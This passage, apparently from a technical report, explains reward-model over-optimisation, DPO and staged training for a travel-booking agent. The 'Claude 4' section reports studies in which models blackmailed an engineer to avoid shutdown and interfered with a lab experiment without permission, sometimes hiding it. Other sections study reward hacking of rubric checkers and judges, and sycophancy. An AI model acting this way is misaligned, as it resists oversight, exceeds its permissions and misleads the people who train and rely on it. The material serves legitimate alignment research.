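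Over-optimisation, also called reward hacking, occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the responses stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then trained policies against the smaller models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the large one.

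The small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, the true gain under reinforcement learning closely followed

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The constant b is larger for smaller reward models. If a is 1 and b is 0.5, the true gain peaks at 1.36, when the KL divergence is about 7.4, and falls to zero at a divergence of about 55. If b is 1 instead, the gain peaks at 1.00, when the divergence is 1. A worse reward model therefore lowers the best achievable result and means training should stop earlier.

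One likely cause of the fall in quality is that the reward model's errors grow as the policy moves toward responses unlike the labelled ones. Simple noise can't explain the fall. If a score were the sum of true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance, choosing higher scores would still raise quality, on average by half as much as the score.

In these experiments, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. True quality depended on how far the policy had moved, with or without a penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that other settings might give a different result. They also found that reward models of any size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The threshold may be lower for today's models, but the travel company has only 500 tool pairs.

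Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. In a simplified model, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence allowed, σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, and p is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt. K should grow only with the logarithm of M, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3. With p at 0.01, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises the ceiling from 3.3σ to 3.9σ.

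They tested the predicted growth on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as judge. The best achievable gain grew roughly with √(log M). Log M fitted almost as well, but M and √M fitted much worse. The tests selected or reweighted sampled responses and did not train a policy.

In this model, if none of the compared responses could answer a refund request, the comparisons can't improve responses to refund requests at all. This conclusion is too pessimistic, because a real reward model can learn from similar responses. Still, the travel company would be wise to set its KL limit for tool tasks as if it had 500 comparisons rather than 10,000.

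DPO has no separate score to exploit, but it deteriorates in a similar way. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. As KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and the formula above fitted the results well. When a low β let the policy move far from the reference model, the best checkpoint often came only a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses, deteriorated less.

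Among models of the same size, accuracy at ranking pairs had no clear relationship with the win rate. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues compare direct methods only with one another, so their results don't show whether these methods deteriorate faster than RLHF under the same mismatch.

Agents can over-optimise rewards for their intermediate steps too. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) describes an image-reading agent that earned reward for tool calls that appeared to suit its goal. Late in training, that reward rose while the reward for correct answers collapsed. In two other runs, where the agent was also rewarded for the information the calls returned, the answer reward stayed stable.

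### Claude 4 and chat-only safety training

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes behaved badly when acting as agents in fictional dilemmas. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 did this and what would stop it.

The vast majority of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat RLHF, with no tool use. That had been enough for earlier models used mainly for chat. The researchers considered whether some part of training had accidentally rewarded bad behaviour, but concluded that a gap in the safety training was largely responsible. Reinforcement learning on harmlessness tasks improved even their baseline model, so the training helped but was not enough. They think that in unfamiliar agent scenarios the model reverted to patterns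 from its pre-training data, which included science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

They first tried to fix the problem by training on near-copies of the test. They generated scenarios in which the model had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which it behaved well. A prompted judge, meaning a language model given written instructions, selected the transcripts. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

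| Extra training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with responses that reason about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers also tried selecting transcripts with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF, an explicit reward model. This worked even worse than using the prompted judge. They believe the preference model was poorly calibrated on good behaviour in these scenarios, even though Anthropic was using it to train Claude.

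To get responses with better reasoning, they added instructions about ethics to the system prompt when sampling and removed them before training. Every response in both versions of the 30-million-token dataset avoided the unethical action, so the drop from 15% to 3% came from how the responses were written.

The advice data looked different from the test. A user described a dilemma and the model gave advice in an ordinary chat, without using tools or acting itself. Training on 3 million tokens of this data worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model also had the lowest overall misbehaviour in a broader assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than later models.

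Response quality mattered most here too. In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, which describes the values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

Kutasov and colleagues also changed the chat environments they used for reinforcement learning. They kept the users' requests the same but added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts. The model then improved faster on the agent tests, even though the tools were never useful for the task. The gain was small, and because the researchers made both changes together, the tools may not account for all of it. For the travel company, listing its tools in chat training tasks would be an easy precaution.

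The case shows that having an explicit reward model doesn't prevent mismatch. Claude 4's reinforcement learning had sampled fresh responses, but mostly to chat prompts, and the preference model's scores were unreliable in the agent scenarios. The case also shows that data can work well without resembling deployment. Well-reasoned advice in a very different format helped a great deal more than near-copies of the test with unremarkable responses, which had little effect.

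That second lesson probably applies better to judgement than to skill. Claude already knew how to use tools and needed to learn what not to do with them. Conversations about when a refund is fair might improve the travel agent's decisions, but they wouldn't teach it which arguments the refund tool requires. None of the experiments compared DPO with RLHF. Most used SFT, although the researchers report similar effects when they used the same prompts in reinforcement learning.

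Fixing the original failures did not remove the wider problem. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for new failures in simulated deployments. In one scenario, a model objected to an experiment at the AI lab where it worked. Claude Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs, though it always told the team. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and hid it in 11. The researchers had designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use.

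### Fresh labels on current outputs

A reward model can become outdated during a single training run. *D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) fitted one to 50,000 pairs and checked its accuracy as the policy changed. On most of the four artificial tasks, accuracy fell, at times to about 50%, no better than guessing.

D2PO is a form of online DPO that keeps its reward model up to date. At intervals, a trusted judge labels a small number of the policy's current pairs, usually those on which the reward model is least certain. Those labels update both the reward model and the policy. The reward model then labels many more pairs, so a few thousand trusted labels can yield tens of thousands of training pairs.

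On a task that rewarded the use of certain words, D2PO with 100 fresh labels matched the score of online DPO trained only on trusted labels, which used 300. The reward model also stayed accurate on the policy's current outputs. Using the policy's implicit reward in place of a separate scorer was less reliable and failed on two tasks, possibly because the policy was also learning from its own noisy labels.

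The benefit was less clear on arithmetic. In a realistic chat setting with 500 fresh labels, D2PO raised the target reward more than the alternatives did, but the gains did not consistently carry over to AlpacaEval. Fresh labels keep a scorer's judgments close to those of whoever provides the labels, so the travel company would still need people who judge by its standard.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied the same idea over four rounds of RLHF. Each round collected preferences on the latest policy's outputs, trained a new reward model and optimised the policy again. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training the reward model on pairs from every round worked much better than using only the newest pairs. Restarting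 each round from the SFT model was safer than continuing from the previous policy, because a policy that had already over-optimised often failed to recover. The policy had only 410 million parameters and a larger reward model supplied the labels, so the number of useful rounds may differ in other setups.

### Adapting the scorer without new labels

The travel company may have thousands of logged refund conversations and nobody to label them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes a method for this situation, called DIAL, which trains a reward model on labelled pairs from one domain, such as chat, and unlabelled text from another, such as the refund logs. A second output, the critic, is trained to distinguish the two domains using the network's internal representations. Training also adjusts those representations to make the critic fail, while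 the reward output learns to rank the labelled pairs.

If the same true preferences apply in both domains, the ranking error obeys

error on target ≤ error on source + (L / 2) · W

where W measures the distance between the two domains and L limits how quickly the reward can change. DIAL tries to reduce both terms. The table compares it with an ordinary reward model and with one trained on labels from the target domain, using a 2-billion-parameter model throughout.

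| Change from labelled to target data | Ordinary | DIAL | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai or Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal text to real internet posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled examples to a full dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short arguments to long essays (rank correlation) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL almost closed the gap when the language or style changed. It helped much less with the shift to long essays, which is the change most like moving from single replies to whole trajectories. On long essays, a simpler method that also imitated the preferred responses did about as well as DIAL.

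None of these tests involved agents, whose tool calls could cause a problem. If tool calls distinguish refund logs from chat, the easiest way to make the critic fail is to remove information about them from the representations. But the reward model needs that information to tell a correct refund from one that was promised and never issued. DIAL therefore seems better suited to new wording or languages than to new actions.

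### Reward models built for tool use

General reward models are unreliable judges of tool calls. Two papers from 2025, both using the name ToolRM, address this. *ToolRM: Outcome Reward Models for Tool-Calling Large Language Models* found that reward models trained on ordinary text preferences often missed key aspects of successful tool use. Those trained on correct and incorrect tool calls outperformed much larger general ones and language model judges. But the paper's test covered only single turns, and *ToolRM: Towards Agentic Tool-Use Reward Modeling* criticises the test's wrong answers as too easy to spot. The second paper offers a harder test of 2,983 examples drawn from multi-turn tasks, with mistakes made by strong models.

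Whole trajectories are even harder to score. Wang and colleagues found that no scorer reached 70% average accuracy on Plan-RewardBench, the benchmark of paired tool-use trajectories, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows some of the results.

| Scorer | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Safety refusals | Irrelevant or missing tools | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inf-ORM, 70B reward model | 65.0% | 69.8% | 58.5% | 66.9% | 69.2% |
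| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B reward model | 61.4% | 75.4% | 56.9% | 65.5% | 66.5% |
| Qwen-Plus, prompted judge | 68.8% | 73.8% | 55.9% | 63.7% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5, prompted judge | 45.8% | 69.4% | 84.8% | 69.7% | 68.5% |

The overall scores are close, but scores on individual slices differ widely. GPT-5 was far better at judging refusals and no better than chance on hard planning. The refusal slice has only 51 pairs and the hard planning slice 73, so differences of a few points there mean little. Newer judges may do better, but a team should still choose its scorer by performance on the slice that matters to it.

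Accuracy also fell sharply when the input exceeded 32,000 tokens, and several scorers then did worse than chance. Judges that read both trajectories together lost the most accuracy, partly because reading both doubles the input length. Accuracy declined more gradually for a reward model that scores one trajectory at a time.

The errors followed patterns that reinforcement learning could exploit. Many judges preferred an agent that made needless tool calls to one that answered directly. They also gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged and for completing the original plan after the user had changed the request. If the travel company trained against such a judge, its agent might learn to look up every booking twice and to retry refunds that can't succeed.

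Asking a judge a narrower question can make its reward more accurate. *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (2025) separates an agent's planner, which calls tools, from the model that writes the final answer. On 925 hand-labelled planner trajectories, a judge asked whether the tool use was complete agreed with the human labels 74.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% for a judge that scored the final answer. The narrower judge was still wrong about a quarter of the time, which leaves many errors that a policy trained on its reward can exploit.

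### Rubrics

A team can also write down what a good response must contain and have a language model check each item. This list, called a rubric, needs no preference pairs, so the travel company could write one for visa applications on the day the tool launches. A refund rubric might give 5 points for refunding the right booking, 2 for saying when the money will arrive and 1 for politeness. A polite response that refunds the right booking but doesn't say when the money will arrive would score 6 out of 8, or 0.75.

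Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the policy can exploit the checker. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak checker (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). At each checkpoint, they counted the rubric items for which the policy had newly earned credit but which a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected.

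| Checker | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak checker, the training score kept rising, but performance on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. About a third of the wrong credits were for responses that contained only one of two things an item required. The strong checker made the same kinds of mistake, about a seventh as often. Splitting compound items into separate ones is an obvious precaution, though the study didn't test it.

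A better checker doesn't fix an incomplete rubric. Even when the model was trained with the strong checker, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among other common exploits.

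To detect the problem during training, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades responses to unfamiliar test scenarios every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. If the training judge's score rises while the stronger judge's score falls, the policy is exploiting the training judge. A judge that is too generous by a constant amount can't produce this pattern, so the stronger judge is useful even if its scores aren't perfectly calibrated.

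Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no second judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and the team compares the probability of those responses with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four training runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. This check can suggest when to stop training, but it can't reveal anything missing from the rubric.

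### When a program can check the result

A verifiable reward can replace a learned one when a program can check the recorded outcome of a task. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to customer service. Part of the training uses a simulated workplace where the model manages calendars, email and customer records. A program replays the model's actions and compares the result with the correct final state, so the reward doesn't depend on how the model words its messages.

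The travel company could do the same with a simulated booking system. For each task, it would specify which booking should change, how much money to refund and what must stay the same. It should include tasks where the right outcome is no refund. Otherwise, the agent could score well by refunding everyone. This check doesn't require old preference pairs, so it works equally well for a tool that appears in none of them.

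Simulator faults need separate treatment. Kojic and colleagues give zero reward when a response can't be scored but retry when the checking service is unavailable. Without that distinction, a correct refund call would get zero reward during a temporary outage, and the agent would learn that the call was a mistake.

A database check doesn't show whether the agent explained a refusal clearly or misled the customer about a fee. Even Kojic and colleagues, who chose verifiable rewards over a learned one, include a language model judge for free-form answers in their system. The travel company could count a learned or rubric score only when the database check passes, so that a warm apology with no refund would receive no reward. The policy could still exploit that score, but only among responses that passed the check.

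## Training in stages: DPO first, online reinforcement learning after

A simulated booking system would give the travel company a reliable reward for refunds and visa applications, but the company's 10,000 preference pairs would still be useful. Most of them show which text replies the raters preferred, which a database check can't measure. DPO can train the model on these preferences in one pass that takes little compute, because it generates no responses. Online reinforcement learning, which takes more compute, can then focus on what the pairs left out, such as a refund call that times out, instead of tone and format.

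Online training takes a lot more compute than DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a reinforcement learning run for a 7-billion-parameter model that took about 15 days, or 6 after the developers improved their software. For the 32-billion-parameter version, they used 20 machines to generate responses and 8 to train on them.

### What each stage hands to the next

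For the travel company, a three-stage pipeline might look like this:

| | SFT | DPO | Online reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Example trajectories with the deployed tools | The preference pairs | Tasks, simulated tools and a reward |
| Starts from | An instruction-tuned model | The SFT model | The DPO model |
| Reference model | None | The SFT model, frozen | The DPO model, frozen, if there is a KL penalty |
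| Hands on | A model whose tool calls run and sometimes succeed | The same skills with better replies | The model to deploy |
| Test for moving on | Some attempts at every kind of task succeed | People prefer the new replies, and tool tasks succeed as often as before | Held-out tasks succeed more often, and the replies are still good |

The model needs to be tested on tool tasks after DPO because GRPO learns only from groups in which the attempts receive different rewards. Suppose the SFT model calls the refund tool in 5% of its attempts at refund requests. A group of eight attempts then has about a 34% chance of containing at least one call. If DPO on mostly text-only pairs cuts the rate to 0.5%, that chance falls to about 4%. If the test shows such a drop, the team could stop DPO earlier or add some tool pairs before paying for online training.

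The tasks for the last stage should also suit the model that DPO produces. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model, the developers sampled eight attempts at each problem from the starting checkpoint and dropped any problem it solved at least six times.

The choice of reference model determines whether DPO's effects last. Suppose DPO has learned an implicit reward r₁ with coefficient β₁, and reinforcement learning then optimises a second reward r₂ with coefficient β₂. If the DPO model becomes the new reference, the best policy is proportional to

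π_dpo · exp( r₂ / β₂ ) = π_SFT · exp( r₁ / β₁ + r₂ / β₂ )

so the new objective keeps the old preferences and adds the new reward to them. If the SFT model stays as the reference, the best policy is proportional to π_SFT · exp( r₂ / β₂ ), which has no trace of r₁.

For example, DPO might multiply the odds of a courteous refund message over a curt one by 20, while the booking check scores both the same. The optimum keeps that factor of 20 if the DPO model is the reference, but returns to the SFT model's odds if the SFT model is the reference. DPO's mistakes persist in the same way. If DPO cut the odds of the correct refund call over a text reply by a factor of 20, and β₂ is 0.1, the call's reward must be 0.3 higher than the reply's to restore the original odds.

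Real runs stop before reaching the optimum, so some of DPO's effects can survive with either reference model. Many runs with verifiable rewards, including Olmo 3's, have no KL penalty and therefore no reference model. In those runs, only the reward can preserve what the model learned from DPO.

### Verma's plan for a web agent

Verma describes this order in detail for an agent that operates a web browser to do tasks such as updating a user's mailing address. The plan takes four weeks, with a test at the end of each week.

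In the first week, the team converts trajectories recorded from Claude into the smaller model's chat format and runs SFT until the model writes valid tool calls unaided. In the second week, an automatic guardrail passes or fails each recorded step. The team then uses DPO to train the model on pairs of passing and failing actions taken from the same page state, and continues only if the guardrail passes more of the new model's steps than the SFT model's.

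In the third week, the team trains the agent with GSPO, a version of GRPO that computes one probability ratio per response instead of one per token. The agent works in a sandboxed browser, and a program checks whether it reached the right page, entered the right values and left the site in the right final state. The team looks for a rising success rate without a collapse in the variety of the agent's outputs. In the last week, the team checks that a real request runs from start to finish on the software that will serve the model.

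The plan can use Claude's trajectories for SFT and DPO but not for GSPO, because GSPO's probability ratios assume that the model being trained wrote the trajectories. Verma describes a way to use stored trajectories in GSPO by recomputing their probabilities under the smaller model. That makes the ratios meaningful, but the trajectories still come from Claude's distribution, so Verma recommends this method only for a warm start or for debugging.

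Verma reports no results for the web agent, so most of this order is a recommendation. The book's measurements support only the first step. In one run without preparatory SFT, the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps because the model could not yet do the task. A search agent's reward also stayed flat until SFT on a few hundred examples taught it to write valid queries. Verma says that comparing whole trajectories instead of single steps lowers the success rate by about 6.5%, but that figure comes from other researchers' work.

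The argument for running DPO before reinforcement learning is that reinforcement learning would otherwise sacrifice politeness or safety for a higher completion rate. But running DPO first doesn't prevent this if the later reward counts only completed tasks. Including politeness and safety in the GSPO reward as well would protect them better. Verma skips preference training for most tasks with a program-checked reward.

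### Published recipes

Several model developers have published their order of training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the order for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) covers an earlier Olmo generation. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes a 2026 model trained without DPO. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) applies all three stages to a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Meta reportedly put DPO last for Llama 4.

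| Model | Order | What guides the last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Verifiable reward |
| OLMo 2 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Verifiable reward |
| Olmo 3 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Verifiable rewards, plus a language model judge for chat |
| Llama 4 | SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO | Preference pairs |
| Llama 3.2 1B experiment | SFT, DPO, GSPO | Verifiable maths reward, with a penalty for overlong answers |
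| Mellum 2 | SFT, reinforcement learning | Verifiable reward |

Some recipes repeat stages. According to Verma, DeepSeek R1's developers ran SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT on the resulting model's best outputs, and then reinforcement learning again. Qwen3's recipe starts with SFT on long reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, a stage that merges different ways of answering, and finally broader reinforcement learning.

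The recipes in the table support following DPO with reinforcement learning on a verifiable reward. They are much weaker evidence for following it with traditional RLHF, because none of them ends with reinforcement learning against a reward model fitted to preference pairs.

The last stage may also bring only a narrow improvement. On five benchmarks held out during development of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 43.8 to 44.9. One benchmark rose from 26.8 to 33.1, and the other four changed by 0.6 points or less.

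### Removing the DPO stage

In the most direct test, the Olmo 3 developers ran reinforcement learning on their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with and without DPO first. The average covers ten benchmarks.

| Training | Average | Following precise instructions | Competition maths (AIME 2025) | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 77.9 | 57.6 | 67.8 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 | 62.7 | 75.1 |
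| SFT, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 82.8 | 62.4 | 70.7 |
| All three | 74.1 | 82.3 | 64.2 | 73.4 |

DPO alone adds 2.6 points, reinforcement learning alone adds 1.8, and the two together add 4.0, slightly less than the sum of the separate gains. Starting reinforcement learning from the SFT model gave marginally better results on instruction following and a set of logic puzzles, so the developers slightly overstate the result when they conclude that this is never better. Each figure comes from a single run, and about a third of the 2.2-point advantage of including DPO comes from one science benchmark. The comparison also doesn't test the reverse order, which Meta chose for Llama 4, so we can't tell whether that would have worked better.

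DPO's contribution here is surprising because Olmo wrote none of the responses. A strong Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote the chosen ones, and a weak one with 0.6 billion wrote the rejected ones. When the developers fine-tuned an earlier version of the SFT model on the chosen responses alone, its average fell from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The model evidently learned something from the contrast between the two responses that it did not learn by imitating the better one.

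Pairs like these are easy to make, but they work only if the chosen response really is better than the rejected one. In the developers' older method, a language model ranked responses from many other models. They first updated it with a better judge, GPT-4.1, and newer models to write the responses, but the results were no better than with the old data. They suspected that nearly all the responses were now good, so they added weak models to the pool and always used the worst response as the rejected one. The new pairs then worked clearly better than the old ones.

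The best DPO checkpoint isn't always the best starting point for reinforcement learning. For the Olmo 3 models that answer without long reasoning, the developers dropped chat pairs whose responses differed by more than 100 tokens in length. The DPO model became more concise and lost points on maths, but it scored higher after reinforcement learning. They suggest that a concise model can fit more useful reasoning into a response limited to 8,000 tokens. They ran reinforcement learning from two DPO checkpoints, one with the best benchmark average and one that people preferred when they tried it, then chose between the finished models.

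The SFT data for the same models contained about 228,000 tool-use examples, but the DPO and reinforcement learning data contained none. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 57.0 on the Berkeley function-calling benchmark after SFT, 58.6 after DPO and 58.8 after reinforcement learning. An online stage can correct the travel company's refund calls only if the agent makes refund calls during that stage.

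### What can go wrong between stages

DPO might narrow the range of outputs that reinforcement learning needs for exploration, though this is harmless if the lost outputs are mostly bad ones. Olmo 3 reports that its DPO model had lower entropy, meaning that it spread its probability over fewer tokens. But on AIME problems, the DPO model was also more likely than the SFT model to find a correct answer within a given number of attempts, up to the 32 tested.

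That result is less reassuring for the travel company. Olmo's pairs included plenty of mathematics, while only 5% of the company's pairs involve tools, so DPO could remove the right tool calls from the model's options, and later training may not restore them. In Verma's measurements, reinforcement learning raised first-attempt accuracy by about two points but lowered the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by about three. Running DPO last, as Meta reportedly did, avoids this problem, but DPO could then damage skills learned in the online stage.

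Reinforcement learning can also undo what DPO achieved. AlpacaEval, which asks a language model to judge chat responses, shows this at several points in Olmo 3's training:

| Olmo 3 model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Longer reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, 7B | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | – |
| Reasoning, 32B | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Direct answers, 7B | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | – |
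| Direct answers, 32B | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | – |

The longer run, which continued from 750 steps to 2,300, raised the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on IFBench, a hard test of instruction following, from 47.6 to 68.1, but erased all of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval. These losses occurred even though a judge scored the chat responses during reinforcement learning, and they might have been worse without it. In a separate run that trained only on instruction following, the AlpacaEval score fell as instruction following improved, whereas a mixed run kept both high. The travel company would therefore need some reward for tone in its last stage, even if DPO had already taught the right tone.

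Some unwanted habits persist through reinforcement learning. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct maths or working code probably does little to reduce sycophancy. Training on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1 led to less sycophancy than training on the pairs from the strong and weak Qwen models. After each stage, it makes sense to repeat the tests from all the earlier ones.

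Every handover can also introduce a technical mismatch. Verma found that the chat template for Qwen3.5 lacks the markers that a popular training library uses to find the model's own tokens. If the library's masking option is on, SFT can then train on no tokens while the run looks normal. In the GSPO stage, an unsuitable loss setting multiplies each advantage by the number of tokens in the response. At deployment, a server configured for a different tool-call format will reject every call, even from an otherwise well-trained agent.

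### Refreshing DPO's responses as it trains

A team can also make DPO itself partly online. Iterative DPO, which greatly improved safety in the 2024 experiments described earlier, does this in a few long rounds. Semi-online DPO shortens each round to s training steps.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues compared several values of s, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For maths, a program checked the answers, and each pair contained a random correct attempt and a random incorrect one. For chat, a reward model scored the responses, and each pair contained the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. A GPT-4 model judged the responses on the two chat benchmarks.

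| Training | Maths (Math500) | Chat (AlpacaEval) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% | 61.1 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | 78.7% | 58.5 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1 |

Even the offline version trained on the starting model's own responses, with labels from the same checker or reward model, so its disadvantage must come from the responses going out of date as the policy changed. When the responses were reasonably recent, the choice between DPO and GRPO mattered much less. GRPO came last among the methods using recent responses on AlpacaEval, but first on Arena-Hard when the newer GPT-4o was the judge.

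The chat results also bear on staged training, because Llama 3's own post-training had already included DPO and online training with a learned reward still brought large further gains. However, some of the rise on AlpacaEval may reflect preferences that automated judges share, and the experiment did not include a comparison model trained without the earlier DPO.

For an agent, the result at s = 100 is the most useful. If it also holds for tool use, the travel company could run its slow booking simulator on a large batch of tasks, train for a while on the results, and then repeat. By contrast, GRPO normally needs new attempts at almost every training step.

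### Adding a KL penalty or a reward model to DPO

HyPO, the method that Song and colleagues derived from their coverage theorem, takes only part of online training. Each step computes the ordinary DPO loss on stored pairs. The current policy also writes responses to unlabelled prompts, and the method uses them to estimate the KL divergence from the reference model. The total loss is

DPO loss on the pairs + λ · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) on the fresh responses

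where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The gradient of the KL term is the average, over fresh responses, of

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) · ∇ log π(y | x)

If DPO has unintentionally made an unapproved refund promise 20 times as likely as under the reference model, the promise's log-ratio is about 3. Whenever the policy generates that promise, the penalty pushes its probability back down, without requiring anyone to label the response or train a reward model.

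On Reddit summaries, HyPO won 50.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, while DPO won 44.4% and drifted further from the reference model. Song and colleagues also report improvements on chat benchmarks. For the travel company, HyPO could stop DPO from damaging replies to refund requests that the pairs don't cover. But the penalty only holds the policy near its starting behaviour, so an agent that handled refunds badly before DPO would still handle them badly.

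Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, do the opposite, adding a reward model to offline training without any fresh sampling. They fit an explicit reward model r to the preferences, score all the training responses once, and train the policy so that its implicit rewards match those scores. For two responses to the same input, the loss is

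( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) − β · [ log-ratio of y₁ − log-ratio of y₂ ] )²

where each log-ratio compares the policy with the reference model. If r scores one response 0.3 above the other and β is 0.1, the loss reaches zero when the gap between the log-ratios is 3, and it rises again if the gap grows wider. The DPO loss for a pair that appears only once keeps falling as the gap grows, however large it gets. Fisch and colleagues point out that β changes how quickly DPO moves toward this extreme but not where it ends up. In a toy model that ignores word order, they show that DPO can move probability from the chosen response to one that repeats a single token over and over.

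Because the scores come from the reward model, the pairs need no human labels. The travel company could collect several attempts at each refund request and include them, which would help with missing responses. Fisch and colleagues prove that distillation matches online RLHF if the responses are diverse enough. But the scores still have to be right, and 500 tool pairs are a weak basis for them. To allow for wrong scores, a cautious version of the method uses several reward models and maximises the improvement under the least favourable one, which amounts to adding another KL penalty. Distillation performed about as well as DPO when the preference data was unbiased and significantly better when it was biased, especially in the cautious version.

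### Combining the stages in one run

A team can also use preferences and verifiable rewards at the same time. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2026) introduces FEST, a method meant to help GRPO with problems so hard that every attempt fails. FEST applies GRPO to about 46,000 maths problems with known answers and adds a DPO loss on just 128 problems with worked solutions. In each DPO pair, the chosen response is the worked solution and the rejected one is the current model's own attempt.

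The DPO gradient raises the probability of the solution and lowers that of the attempt, both with the weight

β · σ( β · [ log-ratio of the attempt − log-ratio of the solution ] )

At the start, both log-ratios are zero and the weight is β / 2. If β is 0.1 and the solution's log-ratio later exceeds the attempt's by 30, the weight falls to about a tenth of its starting value. The demonstrations therefore have less influence as the model learns them, which reduces the risk of memorising such a small set. FEST also uses different values of β depending on whether the model's attempts solve the problem. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, FEST beat methods that used the same 128 examples and could match some that used tens of thousands.

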